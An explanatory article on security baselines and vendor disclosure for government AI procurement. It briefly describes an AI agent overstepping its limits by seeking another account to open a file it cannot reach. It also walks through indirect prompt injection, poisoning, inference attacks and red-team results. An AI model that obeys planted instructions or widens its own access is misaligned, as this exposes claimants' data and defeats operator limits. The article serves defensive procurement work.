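# Minimum security baselines for AI systems in government procurement and their enforcement through vendor disclosure

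## What does it mean to set a security baseline for buying AI?

In government procurement, a security baseline is the minimum set of security practices required for every system at a given risk level. Procurement is the process by which a government chooses a supplier, signs a contract and manages that contract until it ends. Security here means protection against attack, theft and unauthorised access. Governments often use AI contracts to pursue other goals too, such as domestic origin or political neutrality, but a system can meet those goals and still leak what its users type into it.

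A baseline is a set of controls, which are specific safeguards that can be checked, such as logging every access to stored prompts. It usually comes with a duty of disclosure for the vendor, the company that sells the system. The vendor provides documents and test results before the contract, and reports changes and security incidents during it. The agency uses the baseline to set what the vendor must do, and the disclosures to check whether the vendor is doing it.

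Suppose a US benefits agency wants to buy an assistant built on a large language model, AI that reads and writes text. The assistant would read claimants' case files, search the agency's documents and send email. The files contain medical and financial details, and some of their text comes from strangers, who could hide instructions in it for the model to follow.

### How a purchase runs, and where security fits in

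The agency starts by stating its requirements. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, told agencies to involve staff from several fields at this stage. Those staff were to draw up a first list of risks and judge whether the system was likely to have high-impact uses, such as serving as the main basis for deciding who gets a benefit. The risk level chosen here determines which baseline applies. The benefits agency must also decide how much the assistant may do on its own. If a caseworker approves every email before it goes out, an attacker who takes control of the assistant can do less with it.

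An agency can first ask vendors for information during market research. The *Secure by Demand Guide* (2024), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI for buyers of any software, supplies questions for this stage. It warns that buyers tend to check a vendor's enterprise security, meaning how well the company protects its own offices and networks, but neglect product security, meaning how well its products withstand attacks.

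The next step is the solicitation, the document in which the agency invites offers. It should include the baseline and the list of required disclosures, because vendors base their prices on it. An agency can also use solicitations for other kinds of contract to find out about AI it did not set out to buy. OMB told agencies to consider requiring vendors to disclose any AI they use in carrying out such contracts. Many contracts contain little about security. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate and found that 3.0% addressed cybersecurity. That share does not suggest that states were negotiating hard over security, although counting provisions is a crude measure because one well-drafted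 sentence can bind a vendor tightly.

During evaluation, the agency compares the offers and rejects any that miss the baseline, however cheap they are. Evidence that an offer meets the baseline may be a self-attestation (the vendor's signed statement, with no outside check), a third-party assessment by an accredited firm, or the agency's own tests. OMB asked agencies to seek demonstrations, where practicable, in conditions close to real use. For example, the benefits agency could give the assistant a case file containing hidden instructions and see whether it obeys them.

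The contracting officer, the official with legal authority to sign, change and end a US government contract, signs at award. By then, the contract should include any duty the agency will want to enforce later, because a vendor has little reason to take on new duties for free after signing. These duties include reporting incidents, giving notice of changes to the underlying model, and observing limits on government data, which means both what the government puts into the system and what the system produces for it. OMB wanted contracts to permanently bar vendors from training commercial AI on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent.

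Even after an agency signs a contract for an AI system, a government official must formally decide to let the system handle government data. This decision, called an authorization, can allow less than the agency has bought. For example, the official can let an assistant read files but not use email.

Once the agency puts the system to work, in the phase that contract staff call performance, it depends on what the vendor discloses. The vendor may replace the model or discover that someone has been copying stored files, and the agency may be unable to see either for itself. Records help with this, and CISA and the FBI advise cloud vendors to keep security logs for at least six months and give customers access to them at no extra charge.

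Renewal lets the agency apply a newer baseline to an older contract. OMB did this when it extended its memo to any renewal option that an agency exercised more than 180 days after the memo came out. Kim and Kesari's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would make a vendor fact sheet a condition of both award and renewal. Some state AI contracts run for a decade or more, so an agency that renews without checking the contract against the newer baseline may wait years for another chance.

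### Why a buyer needs both a minimum and a duty to disclose

One reason to set a minimum is that buyers cannot see how secure a product is. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) compares software to the used cars in economist George Akerlof's model. In the model, a town has 50 good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones ("lemons"), worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers can tell them apart. A buyer choosing blind gets a car worth $1,500 on average and will pay no more than that, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price. Only the lemons are left for sale, so the price drops towards $1,000.

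The half-and-half split is not what drives the result. If a share *q* of the cars is good, the buyer offers 1,000 + 1,000*q* dollars, which is below 2,000 as long as there is a single lemon in town. (Real sellers will often accept somewhat less than a good car is worth, so real markets need not unravel completely.)

A vendor that spends heavily on security testing has to recover the cost, but the buyer cannot see what the money bought, and a rival that skipped the testing can charge less. If the agency sets a baseline and excludes products that fall below it, vendors can no longer win by skipping the required work. This only helps if somebody checks that products meet the baseline. Anderson and Moore cite a study by Benjamin Edelman of trust certificates for websites, which found that about 3% of all sites were malicious, compared with about 8% of the sites that one large certifier had approved.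 Dubious companies had the most to gain from a certificate. A baseline enforced through assessors whom the vendor picks and pays could fail in the same way.

Anderson and Moore also point out that vendors often do not know how secure their own software is. An agency will learn little by asking such a vendor to disclose what it knows. The agency has to require the vendor to run the tests and hand over the results.

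*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on whether buyers use disclosures well. Participants did tasks such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, and in each round they could delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor ("lemons"). Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw each system's accuracy. A further group, in a market with many lemons, also saw a score for the quality of each system's data. Showing accuracy alone led people to avoid bad systems at high rates. The gain was large enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons, though it shrank when lemons dominated the market. Participants with full information still delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and ended up about 20% worse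 off than if they had delegated everything.

The experiment tested accuracy rather than security, and the researchers supplied the labels, so vendors could not skew them. It modestly supports the view that a few reliable indicators are useful even when incomplete, but not the idea that a longer disclosure form is automatically better.

All of that concerns the choice on the day of purchase. Afterwards the agency faces what economists call hidden action, where one party to a deal can affect the outcome in ways the other cannot observe. The usual example is a driver who gets careless once insured. A vendor might put off fixing a flaw or keep quiet about a break-in, and a check it passed when the contract was awarded does not protect the agency against either.

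Incentives make this worse when the party guarding a system is not the party that suffers if it fails. In Anderson and Moore's example of cash machines, US banks generally had to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could mostly insist that their systems were secure and the customer was wrong. The British banks spent more on security and still had more fraud, apparently because staff grew careless when they knew that complaints would be dismissed. At the benefits agency, the claimants suffer when files leak. A duty to report incidents, backed by penalties, makes the vendor bear some of the loss. Disclosure without a minimum would also be inadequate, since the agency might learn that its system was weak and have no contractual right to demand better security.

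### Where the idea came from

Congress required minimum security for government information systems well before anyone proposed it for AI. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA), as it stands in the U.S. Code (2008), required agencies to protect information in proportion to the risk and the size of the possible harm, and to test their controls at least once a year. The duty extended to vendors because the act also covered systems that contractors run for an agency. Congress assigned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write the standards.

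NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), also known as FIPS 200, describes how a federal agency selects security controls for a system. The agency first uses a companion standard, FIPS 199, to rate the system low, moderate or high on confidentiality, integrity (protection against improper changes) and availability. The highest rating becomes the level of the whole system. If the benefits agency rates its assistant moderate on confidentiality and low on the rest, the assistant is a moderate-impact system, but a single high rating would make it a high-impact one. FIPS 200 sets minimum requirements in 17 areas, from access control to incident response. The agency meets them with controls from a catalogue, SP 800-53, which has a baseline for each level. The agency can make some changes to the baseline, such as substituting an equivalent safeguard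 for a prescribed one. A senior official then authorises the system and explicitly accepts the risk of running it.

These ratings measure how bad a breach would be, but not how easy the system is to attack. Ease of attack was the main worry of Marcus Comiter, whose August 2019 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, proposed "AI Security Compliance" programmes modelled on PCI, the payment card industry's security rules. Comiter argued that programmers cannot patch many weaknesses of AI as they would patch a bug, because the weaknesses come from the way models learn, and that the sensible aim was therefore to make attacks harder and limit the damage.

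In the planning stage of Comiter's scheme, an organisation runs a suitability test that weighs the system's value, how easily someone could attack it, the damage an attack would do, what the organisation would lose without the system, and whether an alternative to AI would work. It also reviews how it collects and shares data. In the implementation stage, it protects datasets and models as carefully as passwords and watches for signs that someone is probing the system. In the mitigation stage, it writes response plans in advance and maps which systems share data or models, so that when one is compromised, staff know immediately which others may also be affected.

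Government agencies would have to comply when they use AI, and companies would have to comply before selling AI to the government. A waiver would be available where a successful attack would have no effect. Few systems worth buying would meet that condition, and the benefits assistant clearly would not. Unlike a baseline, the suitability test can show that the agency should give the AI less autonomy or not buy it at all.

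The Belfer Center report also acknowledges that publishing datasets and models helps attackers as much as it helps outsiders check a system for fairness. Comiter suggested restricting fairness audits to a trusted third party. The same reasoning favours having vendors disclose sensitive details to the buyer in confidence rather than publish them.

Matthew Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, took up the contracting side. This brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) looks at how cybersecurity rules for federal suppliers had worked out and draws five lessons. Agencies had trouble matching requirements to risk, deciding how far to take vendors at their word, training their own staff, and overseeing outside auditors. On incident reporting the experience was better: more companies took part once contracts required it. Schoemaker's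 recommendations for AI follow from these:

1. Develop standards for rating the risk and potential impact of AI systems, with risk management practices to suit each category.
2. Let the risk of the system decide how thoroughly the government verifies compliance, since audits are expensive.
3. Train the federal acquisition workforce in the AI standards, and make the training mandatory.
4. Use third-party auditors to support assessments, keep final approval with the government, and set up a centre of excellence to provide oversight.
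5. Use contract rules to encourage vendors to report AI incidents and share them across agencies, and compel them where necessary.

Schoemaker's advice covers AI risk in general, including bias, but it applies to security with little change. The argument about the government's leverage is weaker. The US government awards over $760 billion in contracts a year, and suppliers often extend the practices it demands to their commercial customers, but AI accounted for only $3.3 billion of awards in 2022, less than 0.5%. That share has probably grown since, but an AI company with a large private market can turn down a federal contract more easily than a defence contractor can.

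The advice on auditors is based on two federal experiences with outside assessors. They have worked fairly well in FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud services, where they examine a single product and the government makes the decision. A Defense Department plan to have outside firms certify whole companies before they could bid met strong resistance, partly because the assessor would in effect have decided who could compete. Schoemaker expects AI to resemble the cloud case, since vendors will mostly sell it as a product. This is less clear for an assistant with access to case files and an email account, because much of the danger depends on how the agency connects it to its systems.

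Agencies can already use the impact levels to sort such an assistant by the harm a breach would do, but the AI-specific controls to go with those levels were still in development in October 2026. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (the name follows a September 2026 executive order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI"), NIST is adapting its catalogue of controls for several kinds of system, including language-model assistants and AI agents.

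## What should the baseline require of an AI system?

To choose safeguards for its assistant, the benefits agency needs to know what an attacker might want from the system and how they could get it.

### What attackers go after

An attacker can break into a server and copy the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, or ask the model a very large number of questions and train an imitation on the answers. The vendor loses a trade secret, but the theft also puts the agency at risk, because a thief with a copy can test attacks on it in private, with no query limits or logs, and then try whatever works on the agency's assistant. If the vendor has trained the model further on case files, the weights may also contain traces of them. Some vendors build on models whose weights anyone can download. Those weights don't need to be kept secret, but the agency still needs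 to know that nobody has swapped the file for an altered one.

Data poisoning is an attack that corrupts training or reference data to change a model's behaviour. According to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, developers who train on public data are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. Reference data, the documents an assistant searches while it works, is an easier target because the attacker needs no access to the training process. Someone with editing rights to the agency's policy manual could change one income threshold, and the assistant would give the wrong figure to every caseworker who asked.

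Prompts and outputs leak in more ways than case files do. Copies accumulate in the vendor's logs, where an intruder or a curious employee can read them. A model trained on sensitive records can also reveal them in its answers. ETSI lists two such attacks: model inversion, where an attacker infers facts about the training data from the outputs, and membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data comes from a benefits agency, a person's inclusion may itself be sensitive.

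To read files and send email, the assistant also needs credentials, such as passwords or access keys. An attacker can steal these, or can use them without stealing them through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the model reads so that the model follows them. Indirect prompt injection matters most here. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes it as placing the instructions in content that the agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or a web page. A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, so it cannot reliably tell a caseworker's request from a sentence in a claimant's letter worded like a request. If it follows the letter, it does so with its own valid credentials, and the mail server handles the result as an email from an authorised account.

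An attacker can also tamper with a component before it reaches the vendor, for instance a software library, a downloaded model or a plug-in that connects the assistant to a calendar.

Some harm involves no attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary told it to take. For example, an assistant that cannot open a file it needs might look for another account that can. Calling this a security problem stretches the term, but the result is still unauthorised access, and many of the same controls prevent it.

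This list will keep changing, so a baseline that names attacks individually will need regular updating. In November 2026, NIST released a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which now focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

### Three layers of control

Ordinary IT security covers most of the assistant. Its servers need patching, its accounts need managing, and an intruder with a stolen administrator password can attack it without crafting any prompts. The controls are familiar, such as encryption, access rules, backups and logs. If the vendor's cloud service already has a government authorization, much of the evidence for these controls may exist before the AI purchase begins.

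AI-specific controls protect the model and its data. They include records of where training data came from, checks that the model file is the one the vendor released, limits on how fast a customer can query the model, and tests in which specialists attack it with hostile prompts.

Agent controls limit what the system may do with its tools. An agent typically consists of a model and what NIST, NSA and CISA call scaffolding, software that gives the model tools and lets it act. Agent controls work best in the scaffolding or the tools, because ordinary code there can block an action regardless of what the model has read.

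In practice, ordinary and AI-specific controls overlap. Suppose that only the caseworker assigned to a claim may open its file. This is an ordinary access rule that the agency probably had long before it had an assistant. But if the vendor gives the assistant an account that can open every file, the rule no longer works, because other caseworkers, or instructions in a letter the assistant reads, can get it to open the file. Limiting the assistant to the permissions of whoever is using it restores the rule. A buyer who checked only the AI-specific controls would miss this problem. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, says that AI-specific measures should complement established security practices rather than replace them.

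### The published control sets

An agency can base its baseline on an existing text. The most complete one it can cite is the European standard EN 304 223, which began as a voluntary UK code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, issued a technical specification in April of that year and the full standard in December. The standard builds on the UK code and on earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw anything that conflicted with it.

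The ETSI standard has 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, the April version contains 72 separate trackable items. One provision limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those its function requires, and only after a risk assessment. Another requires developers who sell access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) to apply controls against attacks through it, such as query rate limits.

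ETSI's text uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and several of the provisions a buyer would want most are only recommendations. Vendors must test a system before release, but the standard only recommends that they use independent testers, share the findings with the customer, and retest after a major update. Similarly, whoever operates the system must keep logs, but analysing them is only recommended. A contract that requires only compliance with the standard leaves these recommendations optional, so the agency has to write the ones it cares about into the contract as duties.

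ETSI also divides responsibility by role, assigning most duties to "developers", who create or adapt the AI, or to "system operators", who deploy and maintain it. A vendor that hosts the assistant for the agency is probably both. If the agency runs the assistant on its own servers, the agency becomes an operator and must log what the system does. Each side may assume the other is keeping the logs unless the contract specifies each side's role.

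NIST is taking a different approach with its control overlays, which adapt the existing SP 800-53 catalogue to a type of system by selecting controls and explaining how they apply. For example, the catalogue's least privilege control limits users, and processes acting for users, to the access they need for their assigned tasks. The control already covers AI agents, because an agent is a process acting for a user. But agencies lack guidance on how to determine the access needed by a system that chooses which files to open, and an overlay can provide it. NIST has proposed overlays for language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

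The overlays would suit a federal buyer because its staff already assess systems against SP 800-53, but the drafts are late. According to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, expected in May 2026 that a draft overlay for predictive AI would come out that summer and one for agents by early autumn, with final versions by 2027. In late October the project's page still offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive overlay from January 2026. That outline would not cover the benefits assistant anyway, because predictive AI scores or forecasts things.

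NIST's other project is more general. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome is that an organisation sets its access permissions by policy, enforces and reviews them, and follows least privilege, but the framework doesn't specify how. The profile's advice covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first bears directly on what an agency buys. The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft. NIST was still reviewing comments on the project, now called the *Cyber AI Profile*, after further working sessions in April and May 2026.

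The main government text on AI agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), co-written with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is not binding. It groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure (how the parts of a system interact) and accountability, and gives practices for designing, developing and deploying agents. It recommends that organisations never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and that they use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

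The second recommendation is probably best read as advice about order: an agency should start the benefits assistant on the public policy manual and give it access to case files only after the controls have worked for a while. Read literally, the recommendation would rule out the assistant, which reads medical records, but a warning against *broad* access to sensitive data would be unnecessary if agents were never to have any. The guidance's conclusion, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also supports a gradual approach. It says organisations should deploy agents incrementally and put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains". An agency that goes straight to case files should at least record why it departed from the advice of six national cyber agencies.

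The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are newer but narrower. They are voluntary and mainly address companies that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to organisations that deploy them. The ten practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, securing the monitors, and verifying that containment works before restarting an agent after an incident. The restart rule would suit a government contract well, because a vendor under pressure to restore service might otherwise restart the agent before anyone understood what had gone wrong.

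### The benefits assistant, control by control

The table below applies these texts to the benefits agency. Many of the controls adapt ETSI's provisions, with details filled in for this system. The last column lists evidence that would persuade a sceptical official that the vendor has implemented the control and not only documented it.

| Asset | Attack | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case files | A letter contains hidden instructions to open other claimants' files | The assistant works under the caseworker's permissions and can open only the current case | Test with planted instructions; log entries showing refused requests |
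| Email tool | Hidden instructions tell the assistant to send data to an outsider | A caseworker approves each email, and the mail server blocks unapproved addresses | A test email to an unapproved address fails and triggers an alert |
| Credentials | An intruder steals the assistant's access key | A separate account for the assistant; short-lived keys stored where the model cannot read them | Account and permission list; key expiry settings; proof that an old key no longer works |
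| Reference documents | Somebody alters the policy manual | Only named staff can edit; the system keeps every version | Change history; record of a drill that restored an earlier version |
| Training data | Poisoned web pages alter the model's behaviour | The vendor records the source and date of its data and tests the model before release | Sample of the records; test report for the exact version on sale |
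| Model weights | An intruder copies the file or replaces it | Restricted access; query limits; a published digital fingerprint for the file | Access logs; a fingerprint of the running model that matches the published one |
| Prompts and outputs | An insider reads stored conversations | Encryption; a log of every access; deletion after a fixed period | Sample of the access log; a search for an expired record that finds nothing |
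| Outside components | A supplier ships a tampered plug-in | An inventory of components; a risk assessment before each addition | AI bill of materials (a machine-readable parts list); assessments for recent additions |

The digital fingerprint in the row on weights is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Even a slight change to the file produces a different code. ETSI requires developers to release hashes for model components that they pass on to others. A matching hash proves that the file is the one the vendor released, but not whether the vendor trained the model on poisoned data.

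Access permissions, human approval and email restrictions can keep data inside an agency even when the model fails to resist a malicious instruction. Suppose a letter contains a line in white text telling the assistant to collect the bank details of ten other claimants and email them to an outside address, and the assistant tries to comply. The file system denies access because the caseworker has no right to those ten files. If the permissions are set wrongly and the files open, the assistant drafts an email, which the caseworker can reject. If the caseworker approves it by mistake, the mail server blocks the address.

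The controls work less well if the hidden line in the letter tells the assistant to report that the claimant meets every condition for the benefit. The assistant needs only its normal permissions to write this false summary, and the caseworker may approve the claim. Limits on the assistant's tools restrict what an attacker can reach but do little to ensure that what it writes is true. The agency therefore also needs caseworkers to check key facts in the original documents, perhaps with the assistant linking each statement to its source.

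Both stories depend on human approval, and people who approve a great many emails a day stop reading them. ETSI partly addresses this by requiring developers or operators to build and verify technical measures that ensure human oversight reduces the risk when it is used as a control. The agency could test its approval step by adding bad drafts to the queue and counting how many the caseworkers catch. If they catch half, the step is about half as effective as the table suggests.

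ETSI also requires developers to manage the risk from functions that a system has but does not need. If the assistant never has to read images, the vendor can switch off image input so that attackers cannot hide instructions in images. This takes almost no effort, but buyers easily overlook it because vendors advertise extra functions as benefits.

### Why no baseline can require immunity

It would be simpler to demand a model that ignores hidden instructions. Nobody has shown that they can supply one.

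*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public test of 2025, a contest in which participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts got an agent to break its rules, for example by opening data it should not have opened. Only about 3% of attempts succeeded, but an attacker can keep trying. When the researchers reused the strongest attacks on 19 models, nearly all the models broke the rules for most of the behaviours tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger or more capable models were not much more robust, so an agency cannot count on solving the problem by buying a better model.

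Vendors also sell defences to put around a model, such as filters that scan incoming text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 of these defences from the research literature. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks got through. When attackers could study each defence and adapt to it, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the 12. The original tests had mainly used fixed lists of known attacks, and a defence can pass such a test if it is designed to block the attacks on the list.

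Resistance to these attacks has improved. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.5 model succeeded about 1% of the time when the model was working in a web browser, even though the attacker could adapt. The company added that 1% was still a meaningful risk. If each hostile letter had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of *n* letters would work is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 39% for 50 letters and 63% for 100. (Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again, but a patient attacker also learns from the failures.) All of these results come from 2025 models, which vendors have since replaced. An agency should therefore ask for results on the version it is buying, from attackers who adapt. Salbego's 2026 study of 14 models is a useful template because it combines adaptive attacks with a design that isolates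 one variable at a time, which a buyer needs to tell whether a low score comes from the model or from the safeguards around it.

Better training will not bring the rate to zero, and there is now a proof of this for one broad kind of defence. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), a scientist at NIST, treats a system's guardrails as a finite set of rules for deciding which prompts to process and which to block. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of consistent rules can prove every true statement in mathematics. Adding a missing truth as a new rule still leaves other truths that the rules cannot prove. Similarly, some prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails, and after a patch there will be another.

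The proof gives attackers no method for finding the prompt, as NIST pointed out when it announced the result in June 2026, and it sets no limit on how long the search might take. Guardrails are therefore still worth paying for. Vassilev advises continually attacking one's own system, updating the guardrails with what turns up, and planning for quick recovery, to make a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. For a procurement officer, this means that even thorough testing before the award is out of date within months if the vendor then stops testing.

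The proof also concerns rules that sort prompts into good and bad, so it doesn't cover a mail server that delivers only to a short list of addresses. The server doesn't process prompts, and no wording in a claimant's letter can change the list. It may have bugs, but ordinary IT security deals with those. This is the main reason a baseline can require containment and least privilege even though it cannot require immunity. A vendor can promise that the assistant has no access to other claimants' files, and the agency can check. A vendor that promises the assistant will never follow a hidden instruction is either ignorant or dishonest, and a contract that requires this promise will favour vendors who are willing to make it anyway.

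The programmer Simon Willison suggested a useful test for where containment matters most, which is whether a system has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can send information out. He named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. An attacker needs all three to steal data by prompt injection, so removing any one prevents this kind of theft. The benefits assistant has all three, and the agency cannot easily stop it reading claimants' letters because that is its job. But the agency could split the work between one assistant that reads the files and has no email, and another that drafts routine emails from a template without seeing any letters. Caseworkers would lose some convenience, but the agency would depend much less on the model behaving well.

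The baseline should also require vendors to disclose security threats they find but cannot resolve. ETSI's standard requires developers to tell operators about such threats, and operators to tell users. Prompt injection is the obvious example. If a vendor reports which attacks still work and how often they succeed, the agency can plan around them.

### Fixed controls or outcome targets

A baseline can prescribe a control ("store every access key outside the model's reach") or set a target and let the vendor choose the method ("no test attack obtains a key"). Prescribed controls are easier to enforce. An assessor can check whether the control is in place, vendors know what to price, and in a dispute neither side has to argue about what counts as good enough. But prescribed controls become outdated. A control written for chatbots in 2024 may be useless for agents in 2026, and a vendor that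 keeps it to satisfy the contract may neglect a better one.

Targets go out of date more slowly, and a vendor can benefit from finding a cheaper way to meet them. But they can also be too vague to mean anything. One ETSI provision requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are designed "to withstand adversarial AI attacks". Read strictly, this requires immunity to such attacks, which nobody can deliver. Another provision allows for AI systems carrying a higher level of risk even after controls are in place, and a third lets operators take cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" into account when choosing controls. That is reasonable advice for a company managing its own affairs, but in a government contract it could let the vendor decide how much risk to accept on the claimants' behalf.

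A numerical target is useful only if the contract also specifies the test. Adaptive attackers broke most of the 12 published defences using different attacks from those in the original papers, though the defences themselves were unchanged. If an agency required "under 1% of attacks succeeding" without specifying the method, a vendor could meet the target by testing against outdated attacks. The agency would have to specify who attacks, how many attempts they get, whether they may adapt, and what counts as success.

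Prescribed controls and measured targets suit different parts of the system. Permissions, keys, logs and address lists live in ordinary software, where a control is either present or absent, so the baseline may as well prescribe them. The model's resistance to hostile text is a matter of degree and changes with every update, so the baseline should set a measured target and require retesting on a schedule. A good score on resistance should not excuse a missing control. The score is only an estimate from a sample of attacks, whereas withholding a permission also protects against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

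### One floor or several tiers

The government has to decide whether every AI system its agencies buy should meet the same baseline. A single baseline has several advantages. Nobody has to rate each system's risk, so nobody can understate it to save money or time. A vendor that sells one product to forty agencies can submit its evidence once. A single baseline also covers systems that look harmless but are sometimes connected to riskier ones, which an intruder could reach through a neglected chatbot.

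It is hard to set a single baseline for all AI systems. Requirements strict enough for an assistant that reads medical records will price out a small firm selling a chatbot that gives office opening hours from a public web page, while requirements light enough for the chatbot will leave the medical records unprotected. A single baseline will also tend to weaken, because every vendor that cannot meet it has a reason to lobby against it and few people will lobby to raise it.

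Tiers avoid this, and US agencies already use them, classifying systems as low, moderate or high impact. But an attacker could do much more with an assistant that sends email unsupervised than with one that only drafts text, even if both have the same files and the same rating. NIST's overlays would account for this difference. Washington Technology describes them as sets of baselines tailored to different AI systems, and a single agent would get a different overlay from a group of agents.

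The drawback is complexity. Three impact levels and five overlays could make fifteen combinations, and real systems will fit several of them. Schoemaker found that agencies had trouble matching cybersecurity requirements to risk even before AI. A contracting officer who faces fifteen versions of the baseline may well pick the one the vendor suggests.

A workable compromise would be a short list of controls for every system, with additions that depend on facts anyone can check. The list might include controls that cost little and that no serious vendor should lack, such as a separate account for the system, logs, and a published way for outsiders to report flaws. If the system holds non-public data, the agency adds the controls for its impact level. If it also reads text from strangers, the vendor must supply results from adaptive attack tests, and if it can act without a person's approval,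 the limits on its tools become mandatory. The opening-hours chatbot would need only the basic controls, provided it only answers from a public page. The benefits assistant would need nearly all the additions, though the agency could avoid some by having a caseworker approve every email. This gives vendors and agencies a reason to build systems with less power, which a scale based only on the sensitivity of the data does not.

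## How can a buyer check a vendor's claims before award?

Every vendor that wants the benefits agency's contract will say it meets the baseline. Suppose the baseline requires that the assistant open only files its user has a right to see. The agency could accept the vendor's signed self-attestation, ask for a third-party assessment, or have one of its own staff log in as a caseworker and ask the assistant for a file that the caseworker has no right to see.

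A vendor's signature on its security claims costs the agency almost nothing, but it shows only that someone at the company was willing to sign. It has a little value because a vendor that knowingly lies risks a lawsuit, and filling in a form sometimes makes a company notice a gap. Some vendors will lie anyway, but honest error is probably more common. For example, a manager may sign because the design document includes the permissions rule, even though nobody has checked whether the live system follows it.

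An outside assessor checks settings, samples logs and interviews staff, so the agency learns whether the controls existed at the time of the visit. The vendor usually chooses the assessor and pays the fee, which it adds to its price. Letting vendors choose sends business to lenient assessors. One website certifier, for example, approved a disproportionate share of malicious sites. Assessors also work from a checklist, and if it predates AI agents, they can report no problems without testing for hidden instructions.

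A test by the agency's own staff shows how the system responded to attempted misuse on the kind of files the agency handles. Testing requires skilled people and access to a working system, and it can't cover everything. For example, prompting the system won't reveal which of the vendor's employees can read stored conversations. Agency staff can test the permissions rule themselves, but the agency needs an assessor to check what happens inside the vendor's company. For some of the system's history, such as where the training data came from, the agency may have little evidence besides the vendor's word.

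### Signatures for software, 2022 to 2026

The US government has tried relying on vendors' signed attestations for ordinary software. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network software, and that federal agencies had installed it. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order on cybersecurity. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) recounts, NIST then published a framework of practices for developing software securely. In memos M-22-18 (2022) and M-23-16 (2023), OMB told agencies to obtain attestations from vendors that they had followed NIST's guidance. CISA created a common attestation form and a central repository for the responses.

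The first memo came out in September 2022, but the White House did not approve the attestation form until March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. On 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew both memos through a new one, M-26-05. OMB Director Russell Vought wrote that the old policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome" processes that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He added that it had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had neglected insecure hardware. The administration had already dropped a plan to add the attestation to the federal acquisition rules, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes.

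Agencies can now choose whether to use the attestation form and whether to ask for a list of a product's software components, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). The law firm expects this ad hoc approach to leave vendors less certain of what agencies will ask for.

Not everyone in the industry found the form a burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, written for the software security industry group SAFECode, Lipner says that a company with a mature security programme would produce the evidence anyway. Lipner's main concern was that the attestation covered only some of NIST's recommended practices. OMB and Lipner could both be right about different companies, since a large vendor already has the records and a small one has to create them. A careless vendor can sign without creating them, and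 the agency receives much the same form from all three.

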